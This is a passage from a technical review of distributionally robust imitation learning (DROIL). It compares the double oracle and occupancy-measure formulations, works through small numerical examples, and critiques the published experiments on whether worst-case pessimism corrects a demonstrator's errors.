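In a small task with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, a deterministic time-dependent policy picks an action for every state at every step, making 2,000 choices. There are 4²⁰⁰⁰ such policies, a number with 1,205 digits. If each player in DROIL randomizes over these policies, the table of losses has that many rows and columns. However, listing how likely a player is to be in each state and take each action at each step requires only 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 numbers. Chen and colleagues kept the table but computed only small parts of it, while Bashiri and colleagues replaced it with the 8,000 numbers.

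### Turning the feature constraints into a reward

Both methods begin by removing the rule that the adversary must match the recorded averages μ̃. They use Lagrange multipliers, which replace a constraint with a price for breaking it. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a vector w, the game becomes

min over w, max over q, min over p of L(p, q) + w·(μ(q) − μ̃)

where q can now be any policy. Suppose w is chosen last. If μ(q) differs from μ̃, some w makes the second term as negative as one likes, so the adversary has to match the averages after all. The payoff is linear in each choice separately, so choosing w first gives the same value. For a fixed w, the term w·φ acts as a reward that pays the adversary for behaving like the demonstrator.

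In the earlier choice among three actions, the log records only that the demonstrator plays action 1 with frequency 0.6. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary maximizes the loss by being unpredictable, so it plays all three actions equally often with no bonus, or with a bonus w between 0 and 1 for playing action 1. If w is above 1, it always plays action 1. At exactly w = 1, every frequency of action 1 from 1/3 to 1 gives it the same total, so it can play action 1 with frequency 0.6 and match the log. The game value is then 0.4, as before.

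This suggests a way to find w: raise the payment for a feature when the adversary shows too little of it, and lower it when the adversary shows too much. Chen and colleagues use the update

w ← w − η(μ(q) − μ̃)

where η is a step size. In the example, the adversary's frequency jumps from 1/3 to 1 as w passes 1, so the updates keep overshooting unless η shrinks.

### The double oracle method

Each update of w requires the adversary's equilibrium policy for the current w. Chen and colleagues find it with the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) to plan paths for a robot hiding from sensors. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a player's best reply to a given strategy. The method works as follows:

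1. Give each player a few deterministic policies and compute the losses for these alone.
2. Solve this small game, which gives each player a lottery over its policies.
3. Find the adversary's best reply to the learner's lottery among all policies. If it improves on the current value, add it as a new column and solve the small game again.
4. Do the same for the learner, adding a new row.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither player can improve.

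The final lotteries are an equilibrium of the full game because no policy outside the small table does better. One can also stop early, since the remaining error is at most the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the game value. The adversary's best reply to the learner's current lottery gives the upper bound, and the learner's best reply to the adversary's current lottery gives the lower bound.

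Finding a best reply does not require a search through 4²⁰⁰⁰ policies. Once the learner's lottery is fixed, its probability of being in each state at each step is known. For the adversary, being in state s at step t is then worth

E[ loss(s, Ŝₜ) ] + w·φ(s)

where Ŝₜ is the learner's state at step t. If the learner is in the left lane with probability 0.8 at step 5, for example, being in the right lane at that step earns the adversary 0.8 under the 0-1 loss, plus whatever w pays for it. This is an ordinary planning problem with a reward that changes from step to step, and one can solve it by working backwards from the last step.

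### How slow the double oracle can be

Every round adds at least one policy, and there are finitely many, so the method always finishes. Bashiri and colleagues object that it may have to add exponentially many, since nothing guarantees an equilibrium with only a few policies. For additive losses, however, an equilibrium with at most 8,001 deterministic policies always exists. The loss and the feature expectations depend only on the 8,000 probabilities, and by Carathéodory's theorem a lottery over at most 8,001 deterministic policies can reproduce any achievable list of them. The method may still not find such an equilibrium quickly.

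*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games where double oracle needs exponentially many rounds, even though each game has an equilibrium that uses only one or two policies per player. One of these games could be an imitation task. It has k separate decisions, each between actions 0 and 1. At the first decision, the learner loses if its action differs from the adversary's. At the others, it loses only if it plays 0 when the adversary plays 1, as when a car fails to brake where the demonstrator brakes. If double oracle always breaks ties in the least helpful way, it needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, which is 524,288 for 20 decisions.

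That argument relies on the adversary adding policies that are no better than its current one, and Chen and colleagues' version does not add such policies. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the example fails if each new policy must be an improvement. In their other zero-sum examples, the payoff depends on how the players' whole sequences of moves compare, and an additive loss cannot express that comparison. These results leave open whether Chen and colleagues' version can be exponentially slow on an imitation game.

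In practice, the double oracle method is usually fast. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough, even in very large games. McMahan and colleagues needed between 14 and 47 rounds for their robot. On their smallest map, the method took 1.9 seconds, while solving the whole game as one linear program took 56.8 seconds.

### Replacing policies with probabilities

Let pₜ(s,a) be the probability that the learner is in state s and takes action a at step t, and let qₜ(s,a) be the same for the adversary. Bashiri and colleagues call these state-action marginals. The two players do not influence each other, so the probability that the learner is at one state-action pair while the adversary is at another is the product of two marginals. If M is the table of losses between pairs, the expected total loss is

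L(p, q) = Σₜ pₜ·Mqₜ

The feature expectations are also a weighted sum, μ(q) = Σₜ Φqₜ, where the table Φ lists the features of each pair. The game is therefore

min over w, max over q, min over p of Σₜ pₜ·Mqₜ + w·(Σₜ Φqₜ − μ̃)

where p and q must satisfy the flow constraints that link each step to the next. This has the same value as the game over lotteries, because any marginals that satisfy the constraints belong to some policy, which one recovers by division, as with an occupancy measure.

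Doubling the number of steps squares the number of deterministic policies but only doubles the number of marginals. However, the reformulation requires a loss that is additive over steps. For instance, a loss of 1 whenever two trajectories differ at any step depends on the joint distribution of a player's states across steps, which the marginals do not determine.

### The cost of a stationary policy

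Bashiri and colleagues also give a version for stationary policies. It uses one occupancy measure per player instead of a separate table for each step. In the example, this reduces the 8,000 numbers to 400. The loss is P·MQ, where P and Q are the players' occupancy measures.

This is a different loss, although the formula looks similar. An occupancy measure adds up visits from all steps, so P·MQ compares the learner's state at each step with the adversary's state at every step, including earlier and later ones.

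Suppose a demonstrator alternates between states A and B, starting in A, and everything is deterministic. Let the distance between A and B be 1. Compared step by step, the policy has zero distance from itself. Now compare it by occupancy, with the entries scaled to add up to 1. State A gets 1/(1+γ) and B gets γ/(1+γ), so the distance is

2γ / (1+γ)²

which is 0.499 when γ = 0.9 and approaches one half as γ approaches 1.

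The difference can also change which policy is best. If the learner can wait in A, waiting gives it an occupancy distance of γ/(1+γ), or 0.474, from the demonstrator, which is better than copying the demonstrator exactly. The step-by-step loss correctly ranks copying above waiting, because copying has zero loss.

A different table M can avoid this problem. One of the losses that Bashiri and colleagues tried is positive only when two players take different actions in the same state, so a deterministic policy has zero distance from itself even when distance is measured by occupancy. But any policy that stays in states the demonstrator never visits also has zero distance from the demonstrator, so the features are important for keeping the learner on task.

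### What the penalty on the weights does

The outer search for w is slow because each update requires solving another game. Bashiri and colleagues remove it by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the objective. Write d = μ(q) − μ̃ for the adversary's mismatch. The terms that contain w are then

w·d + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = −d/λ. Substituting this back gives −‖d‖²/λ + ‖d‖²/(2λ), which leaves

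−‖μ(q) − μ̃‖² / (2λ)

The weights no longer appear, and a penalty on the adversary's mismatch replaces the constraint against it. A larger λ weakens this penalty, so the adversary can depart further from the log and the learner relies less on the recorded features.

The choice among three actions shows the effect. The recorded frequency of action 1 is again 0.6.

| λ | Payment w for action 1 | Adversary's frequency of action 1 | Learner's frequency of action 1 |
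|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

When λ is below about 0.27, the penalty changes only the adversary's policy. Above that, the adversary plays all three actions with equal probability and cannot become less predictable. As λ increases further, the learner also moves towards playing the actions equally, as it would if the log were empty.

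Some tolerance is useful because averages from a log are rarely exact. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes the problem when there is one feature for every state-action pair. Most pairs in a large environment never occur in the recordings, so exact matching forbids them for lack of data. The penalty discourages the adversary from visiting these pairs but does not forbid it.

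The guarantee on the learner's loss changes accordingly. If V is the value of the penalised game and the real demonstrator's feature expectations differ from the recorded ones by d, the learner's loss is at most

V + ‖d‖² / (2λ)

With λ = 0.1 in the example, V is 0.45, so the loss is at most 0.45 if the demonstrator's true frequency is 0.6. If the true frequency is 0.5, the loss is at most 0.50. Exact matching gives a tighter bound of 0.40 in the first case but no bound in the second.

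Inconveniently, the penalty's effect depends on the units of the loss. The adversary's mismatch equals λ times the length of w, and w grows in proportion to the loss. Measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the loss by 100, so λ must be divided by 100 to have the same effect.

An unsquared penalty, ε‖w‖, gives a fixed tolerance instead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·d is at least −‖w‖‖d‖, so

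w·d + ε‖w‖ ≥ ‖w‖(ε − ‖d‖)

If ‖d‖ is at most ε, the right side is never negative, and the minimum is zero, at w = 0. If ‖d‖ is larger than ε, a long enough w pointing opposite to d makes the left side arbitrarily negative. The adversary can therefore choose any policy with a mismatch of at most ε, but no others. The designer can set ε, which has the same units as the features, from the expected sampling error. Penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead gives each feature its own tolerance of ε.

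Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, prove for a related game that every convex penalty on the weights corresponds to a penalty on mismatch, its convex conjugate. The quadratic mismatch penalty and the fixed tolerance are two cases of this result.

### The algorithm

With the squared penalty, the adversary's problem is to choose q to maximise

−‖μ(q) − μ̃‖² / (2λ) + min over p of Σₜ pₜ·Mqₜ

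Bashiri and colleagues' algorithm starts from some initial q and repeats three steps.

First, it finds the learner's best reply p\* to the current q. The cost of each action at step t is the matching entry of Mqₜ, and the flow constraints are linear, so finding p\* is a linear program.

Second, it moves q in the direction that most increases the objective. For step t, that direction is

(1/λ) Φᵀ(μ̃ − μ(q)) + Mᵀpₜ\*

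where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. The first term raises the probability of state-action pairs with features that q has too little of. The second raises the probability of pairs that are far from the learner. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the second term, which must be a misprint, since it would move the adversary closer to the learner.

Third, the algorithm repairs q, because after the move q may describe impossible behaviour, such as a car that is in a lane more often than it arrives there. The algorithm replaces q with the closest marginals that satisfy the flow constraints. To find them, it attaches a multiplier to each flow constraint and adjusts the multipliers until the flows balance. For given multipliers, it subtracts the same number from every entry of a table and sets any negative results to zero. It finds the number that makes the total 1 by sorting the entries.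 For example, (0.8, 0.5, −0.1) becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0).

The abstract of the paper presents it as an advantage that the method does not repeatedly solve an inner reinforcement learning problem. But the linear program in the first step is itself a planning problem, and the algorithm solves it in every iteration. Bashiri and colleagues also mention an alternative that avoids this, which is to replace the learner's problem with its dual. The learner's smallest cost equals the largest value of Σ p₀(s)v₀(s) for which

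vₜ(s) ≤ (Mqₜ)(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) vₜ₊₁(s′)

holds for every state, action and step, with v set to zero after the last step. Both players now maximise, so one can solve for q and v together as a single quadratic program. If the features have to match exactly, the quadratic term drops out and the whole game is one linear program.

The single program also gives the learner's policy directly, as the multipliers of these inequalities. The iterative algorithm needs more care. Its linear program usually returns a deterministic best reply, but the minimax policy may have to be random, as in the choice among three actions when the log records nothing.

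### Three policies from one solution

The solution gives three usable policies. The adversary's policy comes from q and has the greatest generalised entropy. The learner's policy comes from p and has the smallest worst-case loss. The third is the best policy when w·φ is treated as a reward function, and an ordinary planner can compute it.

They can differ a lot. In the earlier example with three lanes at positions −1, 0 and 1, the average position in the log was 0.25. Under the 0-1 loss, the solution has w = 1/3, which rewards driving further to the right.

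| Policy | Left | Middle | Right | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Learner's | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best for the learned reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary's policy is the natural choice for simulating the demonstrator because it alone reproduces the recorded average. Only the learner's policy is guaranteed to have a loss of at most the game value, here 0.58. The third policy, always driving on the right, can have a higher loss, such as 0.75 if the demonstrator drives in the middle lane 75% of the time and in the right lane 25% of the time.

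The third policy's advantage is its reward, which can transfer to a new environment with the same features. Bashiri and colleagues used this policy in their highway experiment. However, it relies on w being informative. If the log shows action 1 exactly a third of the time, the adversary matches that frequency even when w = 0, and every w from −½ to 1 solves the unpenalised game. The penalty then selects w = 0, which makes all policies equally good.

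### Training time

Bashiri and colleagues compared their method with the double oracle on simulated grid navigation, using the distance between the two players' positions as the loss. They ran both methods until each converged to within 0.001 and averaged the results over eight repetitions.

| Size | DROIL (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 | 19× |
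| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 | 23× |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 | 24× |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 | 6× |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 | 4× |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 | 6× |

The two methods reached nearly the same solutions, with costs that never differed by more than 1%. The new method was faster at every size, but its advantage fell from about twentyfold to between four- and sixfold as size increased. From size 1,024 to size 5,500, its running time grew by a factor of about 147, while the double oracle's grew by a factor of 35. Bashiri and colleagues conclude that their method scales very well with the number of states. The table shows that it is much faster on small problems, but the double oracle's running time grew more slowly over this range and showed no sign of the exponential growth that motivated the new method.

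They do not define "size", but the values fit 2N³ (the last two after rounding), which is the number of states times the number of steps for an N × N grid with 2N steps. If that is what "size" means, the largest problem was a 14 × 14 grid with 28 steps, or about 22,000 marginals per player with four actions.

McMahan and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the double oracle doing much better than a direct solution. This is probably partly because they had to solve only one game. Chen and colleagues' method runs the double oracle again after every update of w, whereas the penalised formulation finds w and q together. McMahan and colleagues' robot also had an unusually fast oracle, because computing its best reply only required finding a shortest path.

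### Larger problems

The formulation requires known transition probabilities, because they appear in the flow constraints. It also requires finite sets of states and actions and a list of features chosen in advance. The table M grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. A task with 10,000 states and five actions has 50,000 pairs, so M has 2.5 billion entries, which must all be stored unless the loss has a structure that avoids this. Bashiri and colleagues restricted their experiments to small discrete problems and left neural network policies to future work.

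Lee, Choi and Oh had already developed a version with neural networks for one loss, the Brier score. Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, then improves the policy with reinforcement learning. The reward is higher for behaviour that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's, and it includes a bonus for the entropy associated with the Brier score. The algorithm must interact with the environment but does not need a model of it, and the classifier replaces hand-chosen features. On four simulated continuous control tasks, the algorithm achieved higher average returns than existing imitation methods.

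The Brier score makes the game easier to solve because the learner and adversary have the same policy at equilibrium, as they do under the logarithmic loss, so the algorithm has to train only one policy. With the 0-1 loss or a distance, their policies differ, and a similar algorithm would have to train two opposing policies at once.

Other work scales occupancy-measure methods to larger problems, but without this game. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a linear program over occupancy measures and its dual to build an algorithm that learns from samples. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features, so it can handle environments too large for a separate constraint on every state. Both address apprenticeship learning, where the learner tries to match the demonstrator's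 value under an unknown reward, so neither has an imitative loss between two policies. Doko and colleagues do include a worst-case demonstrator and solved their game on a 40 × 40 grid, but they list every state and leave continuous problems to future work.

Game theorists have studied convex Markov games, in which a player's payoff can be a concave function of its occupancy measure. The adversary's penalised objective has this form because it is a linear loss minus a quadratic penalty. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) develops policy gradient methods for two players, which adjust the policies directly instead of solving a program over all states. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the definition to payoffs that depend explicitly on several players' occupancy measures, as P·MQ does. These methods are a plausible way to scale up DROIL, but it appears that no published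 version yet trains both players with neural networks for an arbitrary imitative loss.

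## Whether pessimism about the demonstrator corrects the demonstrator's errors

Bashiri and colleagues recommend DROIL for noisy demonstrations because it avoids optimistic guesses about what the data don't determine. But the demonstrator's mistakes shift the averages recorded in the data, and the worst-case demonstrator has to match those averages. It is not obvious why pessimism about everything else should remove the mistakes.

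The game guarantees that the learner's imitative loss is at most the game value. To conclude from this that the learner will behave well, one needs three premises:

1. The real demonstrator's policy lies in the ambiguity set.
2. The imitative loss measures what matters in the task.
3. A learner that stays close to this demonstrator performs well.

### The real demonstrator and the intended one

Sampling error aside, the first premise is easy to satisfy, because the designer builds the set around what the demonstrator did. But that may be the wrong policy to imitate. Suppose a demonstrator means to take action 1 every time but takes another action by mistake 40% of the time, and the recorded frequencies are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The intended policy, (1, 0, 0), has different averages and lies outside the set, so the guarantee does not cover the learner's distance from it.

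If the designer widens the set to include the intended policy, at a distance of 0.51 from the recorded frequencies, the set also includes the policy that takes all three actions equally often, which is only 0.36 away. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary then plays uniformly and the learner has to do the same, as it would with an empty log. A one-sided set, such as "action 1 at least 60% of the time", would keep the learner on action 1, but the designer must already know which action the demonstrator intended to choose that set.

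A better defence is that DROIL's guarantee neither includes closeness to the intended policy nor requires an optimal demonstrator. The first premise is then true of the person who made the recordings, and the third premise has to account for that person's mistakes.

### What a small imitative loss guarantees

The 0-1 loss counts a harmless difference in lane and a missed red light as one mismatch each. It also counts an improvement on the demonstrator as a mismatch. Even so crude a loss limits how much worse than the demonstrator the learner can be. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state and action that the loss compares. Whenever the two players match, they earn the same reward, and whenever they differ, their rewards differ by at most 1. Let π_L be the learner's policy, π_D the demonstrator's, V(π) the total reward of a policy and G the game value.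 Then

V(π_D) − V(π_L) ≤ L(π_L, π_D) ≤ G

If a task has 20 steps and G is 8, the learner earns at most 8 units less than the demonstrator. Similarly, if the loss is a distance in metres and the reward changes by at most c per metre, the gap is at most c times the loss.

These bounds can be very loose. If the demonstrator chooses among three actions with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an exact copy has the same expected return but a 0-1 loss of 0.54.

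The designer can also pick a loss that suits the task. Bashiri and colleagues tested how much this matters in grid navigation, training stationary policies on 2 to 64 demonstrations with four losses:

- a 0-1 loss on any mismatch between state-action pairs;
- an action loss, which counts only different actions in the same state;
- a table of random numbers;
- the Euclidean distance between the players' positions.

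The policies' score was the misprediction rate, the share of actions that differ from the optimal policy's. The Euclidean loss did best, although the action loss is more similar to the score. This is probably because Euclidean distance distinguishes small errors from large ones, while the 0-1 loss treats almost every pair as equally wrong.

The experiment supports the claim that a well-chosen loss helps. But choosing that loss requires knowing which mismatches matter, and that knowledge is part of what a reward function would have specified. The experiment also probably reused the demonstrations from the timing tests, which came from an optimal policy. If so, it provides little evidence about correcting mistakes.

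### Two parts of the learner's shortfall

Let V\* be the highest value that any policy can achieve. The learner's shortfall from it has two parts:

V\* − V(π_L) = [ V\* − V(π_D) ] + [ V(π_D) − V(π_L) ]

The first bracket is the demonstrator's own shortfall, which does not depend on the learner. The second is the gap between demonstrator and learner, which the game limits only indirectly, through the imitative loss. If the demonstrator falls 30 units short of the optimum and G is 5, the learner may fall 35 units short. Collecting more data and recording more features might reduce G, but would not reduce the demonstrator's shortfall.

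To correct the demonstrator's errors, the learner has to make the second bracket negative, which means outperforming the demonstrator, and nothing in the game rewards that. The third premise is safe when the first bracket is small, as in Bashiri and colleagues' example of imitating top surgeons. But a small first bracket means the demonstrator is near-optimal, and DROIL was supposed to work without assuming that.

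Chen and colleagues point out that when demonstrations are suboptimal, their game produces steadier behaviour than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm because it mixes only policies that are "competitive" with the demonstrated one under the learned weights. However, the adversary's mixture still matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, so if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the mixture has exactly the same value as the demonstrator's policy. The same is true of a learner that samples from MaxEnt IRL, where the second bracket is zero.

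With other losses, the learner's averages can differ from the demonstrator's, so the second bracket can be negative. The strongest argument that DROIL corrects errors depends on this possibility.

### Minority errors and majority errors

If the log records all three action frequencies of the earlier demonstrator, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the ambiguity set contains only the demonstrator's real policy. The learner always plays action 1 under the 0-1 loss and copies the frequencies under the logarithmic loss. Let the best action be worth 1 and the others 0.

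| Best action | Demonstrator's value | Log-loss learner's value | 0-1 learner's value | Demonstrator's shortfall | Gap between demonstrator and 0-1 learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Action 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Action 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If action 1 is best, the demonstrator is wrong less than half the time and the 0-1 learner is never wrong. If action 2 is best, the demonstrator is wrong 70% of the time and the 0-1 learner is always wrong. The guarantee holds in all three rows, including the two where the learner is always wrong, because the gap never exceeds the game value of 0.4.

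If each action were equally likely to be the best, the demonstrator and both learners would all have an expected value of 1/3, since any policy's probabilities add up to 1. The 0-1 learner gains on average only if common actions are more likely to be right. For example, if the chance that an action is best equals its frequency, the 0-1 learner has an expected value of 0.6 and the demonstrator 0.46. Assuming that common actions are more likely to be right is often sensible for slips and for noise that depends on how bad an error is, but not for a shared bias. This assumption is about the demonstrator and doesn't follow from the game.

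The choice of loss can remove a demonstrator's errors without pessimism. Suppose the adversary has no freedom, and a camera operator points the camera at 10° in 90% of recordings and slips to −20° in the other 10%. A learner that minimises the 0-1 or absolute error chooses 10°. One that minimises the squared error chooses the mean, 7°, which keeps part of the slip.

When the log constrains the adversary less, pessimism can undo the correction. If the log records only the frequency of action 2, the 0-1 learner chooses actions 1 and 3 equally often. If action 1 is best, this learner's value is 0.5, which is lower than the demonstrator's.

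### Varied good behaviour and uniform bad behaviour

In tasks with several steps, the 0-1 loss may not even favour the majority. Suppose 60% of drivers correctly cross a river by a bridge and then split evenly among three equally good streets, while the other 40% take a tunnel and stay on one road. The loss compares positions at four steps, one on the crossing and three on the roads beyond it.

A learner that takes the bridge and one of the streets matches 60% of drivers at the first step and 20% at each of the other three, for 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 expected matches. A learner that takes the tunnel matches 40% of drivers at all four steps, for 1.6 expected matches. So the 0-1 learner takes the tunnel even if the log reveals the demonstrators' policy completely, because the bad drivers all make the same mistake while the good drivers split up among streets that are equally good.

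Planning with MaxEnt IRL's weights has the same problem. If the features identify each road, the model gives the tunnel route a probability of 0.4 and each bridge route 0.2, so the tunnel route has the highest reward.

A distance can fix this. Let the bridge side be 1 unit from the tunnel side at every step, and let the middle street be 0.1 from each of its neighbours. Taking the bridge and the middle street has an expected loss of 0.4 + 3 × 0.44 = 1.72, compared with 2.4 for the tunnel. The learner now takes the bridge, because the three streets are nearly the same choice under this distance.

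### Experiments that measure closeness to the demonstrator

Chen and colleagues tested the game on grids where a robot has to reach a target at low cost. Their standard setting was a 9 × 9 grid where moves succeed with probability 0.7, with 100 trajectories for training and 100 for testing. They varied the grid size from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, along with move reliability, the number of trajectories and the amount of noise. The learner's average distance from the demonstrator was consistently lower with the game than with maximum margin planning, and depended little on the number of demonstrations.

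In these tests, each cell's cost is a weighted sum of seven features plus random noise, and the demonstrator follows the optimal policy for the total. More noise therefore means that the features explain less of a perfect demonstrator's behaviour, not that the demonstrator makes more errors. The tests show that the game performs better than maximum margin planning when features are missing, which is useful, but missing features are a different problem from suboptimality.

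Chen and colleagues' second task used a human demonstrator, an experienced camera operator who filmed high school basketball. The learner had to choose the camera's horizontal angle based on the players' positions, using data from 46 sequences averaging about six seconds each. They divided the angle into 61 levels and its speed into five, which gave 305 states. They trained on half the sequences and tested on the rest.

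Ordinary linear regression made the camera jump about as the players moved. A regression that also used the previous camera position started well but drifted away from the operator's path. The game produced smoother motion than ordinary regression and had significantly lower squared and absolute errors. Maximum margin planning's errors were too large to fit on the charts.

Both experiments measure distance from the demonstrator, so they concern only the gap in the second bracket. If the operator habitually reacted half a second late, a learner with the same delay would score better than one that reacted on time.

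### The highway experiment

Bashiri and colleagues' highway experiment comes closer to the question because it uses imperfect demonstrations and scores the learner by the true reward. On a simulated three-lane road, 64 car lengths long, a car can change lanes and go up to four times as fast as the other vehicles, which all move at one constant speed. The task and scoring follow *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011). *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the simulator's true reward as driving as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle.

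The features are the distances to the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane, the car's speed and its lane. No weighted sum of such features can express the rule about police, because it gives the same reward for extra speed whether or not a police car is near. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) reports that, for this reason, methods with linear rewards do worse on this task than nonlinear ones. In its version of the task, the features also distinguish police from civilian vehicles. Bashiri and colleagues do not list such a feature.

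The demonstrations came from a stochastic MaxEnt policy, which is roughly an optimal driver with added noise. The experiment compared DROIL with maximum margin planning, Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and LEARCH, a 2009 method that learns a cost function by functional gradient steps. Each method learned from one road and was tested on that road and four new ones. The tests computed the best deterministic policy for each learned reward, then measured its misprediction rate and its expected value difference, which is how much true reward the policy loses compared with the optimum.

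DROIL did very well on both measures, on both the original and the new roads. Maximum margin planning and the projection algorithm got worse with more demonstrations. Bashiri and colleagues explain that more examples make the demonstrator's suboptimality more apparent.

More data can make maximum margin planning worse, as happens with the earlier demonstrator who picks the best of three actions 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. From one recording, the method learns to take the recorded action, which is the best one 40% of the time. With unlimited recordings, all three actions tie, and a random choice among them is right a third of the time. A learner that takes the most common action also starts at 40%, but its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of recordings grows.

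The experiment is therefore good evidence that DROIL tolerates this kind of noise better than two older methods that rely on near-optimal behaviour, but weaker evidence that the worst-case demonstrator is the reason.

### MaxEnt IRL as the missing baseline

The most important omission is MaxEnt IRL. The demonstrations follow its noise model, and Bashiri and colleagues had just proved that MaxEnt IRL is DROIL with the logarithmic loss. Including it would have shown whether changing the loss brings any benefit.

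There was also reason to expect MaxEnt IRL to do well, because Levine and colleagues had found that it consistently did better on the same protocol than the three baselines Bashiri and colleagues used. So did GPIRL, which combines the MaxEnt noise model with a nonlinear reward, and FIRL, which constructs its own features. On the highway task, Levine and colleagues list GPIRL, FIRL and a version of MaxEnt IRL that favours sparse weights as the three best methods. Beating the three baselines therefore does not show that DROIL beats any of these methods.

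The example with three actions suggests that the difference may be small when both methods plan with their learned rewards. If the logged action frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DROIL with the 0-1 loss learns a reward 1 unit higher for action 1 than for actions 2 and 3. MaxEnt IRL learns rewards equal to the logarithms of the frequencies, about −0.5, −1.2 and −2.3. The best policy under either reward is always to take action 1.

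The two rewards differ if action 1 becomes unavailable on a new road. The MaxEnt reward then favours action 2, which is right if the demonstrator makes less serious errors more often. The reward from the 0-1 game gives actions 2 and 3 equal value. MaxEnt IRL could therefore transfer better when its noise model is correct, as it is for the highway demonstrations.

### Noise that leaves the best action on top

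The experiment varied the number of demonstrations but not the amount of noise. Adding demonstrations makes the estimate of the demonstrator's error rate more precise but does not increase the rate itself. Testing how much error DROIL tolerates would require making the demonstrator more random while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed.

Even that would test only errors that are convenient for the method. In a single choice, MaxEnt noise always leaves the best action the most likely. This can fail in longer tasks, but the demonstrator still aims at the true reward. The highway experiment therefore includes no driver who consistently wants the wrong thing, such as one who does not care about the police rule. Such a driver would speed past police cars in most recordings, and a learner that sharpens common behaviour would speed past them even more consistently.

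*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) separates these two kinds of error. Its model, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator a precision parameter, which sets how random their actions are, and an accuracy parameter, which describes how far the reward they pursue is from the true one. It estimates both along with the shared reward. In these terms, the highway drivers have limited precision but perfect accuracy.

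Levine and colleagues also used human demonstrations, which may contain habits that no formula for noise describes. Bashiri and colleagues used only simulated ones.

### A random loss and a policy outside the guarantee

For the highway task, Bashiri and colleagues gave DROIL a uniformly random loss. This makes the comparison stricter in one respect, because DROIL had no help from a well-chosen loss. But it also means the game value bounds a quantity unrelated to driving, so the second premise fails by design.

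The minimax policy for a random loss can be poor even when the learned reward is useful. In the choice with frequencies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), suppose the random table is as follows.

| | Demonstrator plays 1 | Demonstrator plays 2 | Demonstrator plays 3 | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Learner plays 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

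The minimax learner always plays action 2, which is wrong if the demonstrator's most common action is the best. Against this learner, the adversary gains 0.1 from action 1, 0.8 from action 2 and 0.3 from action 3. It will mix all three in the recorded proportions only if the reward weights offset these differences, so action 1, which has the lowest gain, must have the highest weight. The best policy for the learned reward is then to take action 1.

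This tends to happen because a row with a low expected loss usually has a low entry for the demonstrator's most common action, but it is not guaranteed. For example, if the learner's best row were (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the learned reward would favour action 2.

Bashiri and colleagues scored the best policy for the learned reward, and the game's guarantee does not cover that policy. Their choice was reasonable because scoring random policies would put the other methods at a disadvantage, but the highway results are still evidence about the learned reward and not about the minimax policy. Planning removes some of the demonstrator's noise, both in their method and in MaxEnt IRL.

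The two measures also compare each method with the optimum rather than with the demonstrator, so one cannot tell from them alone whether DROIL drove better than the drivers it learned from.

### Comparisons since 2021

No later published comparison appears to include DROIL. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* came out a year after DROIL and used the same highway simulator, with 4 to 128 demonstrations, but did not test DROIL. Its weighted version of MaxEnt IRL consistently beat ordinary MaxEnt IRL and GPIRL on the training roads, especially with few demonstrations. On new roads the improvement was modest and appeared only with discrete features. The DROIL experiment lacked these baselines.

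Other work on robust imitation mostly addresses different questions. Agrawal and colleagues use the acronym DROIL for imitation under changed dynamics and did not use the game as a baseline. Doko and colleagues compared their method with naive cloning, generative adversarial imitation learning and the linear programming method of Syed and colleagues. Their demonstrator followed the optimal policy for the true reward, so there were no errors to correct.

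The closest later evidence comes from the cursor experiment by Ziebart and colleagues, whose first author also worked on DROIL. The experiment used people's real movements instead of simulated noise. MaxEnt IRL, the special case of DROIL with the logarithmic loss, was sensitive to poor demonstrations. Nobody has tested whether using a 0-1 loss or a distance as the loss would have made it less sensitive.

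## Taking the worst case over the unknown reward

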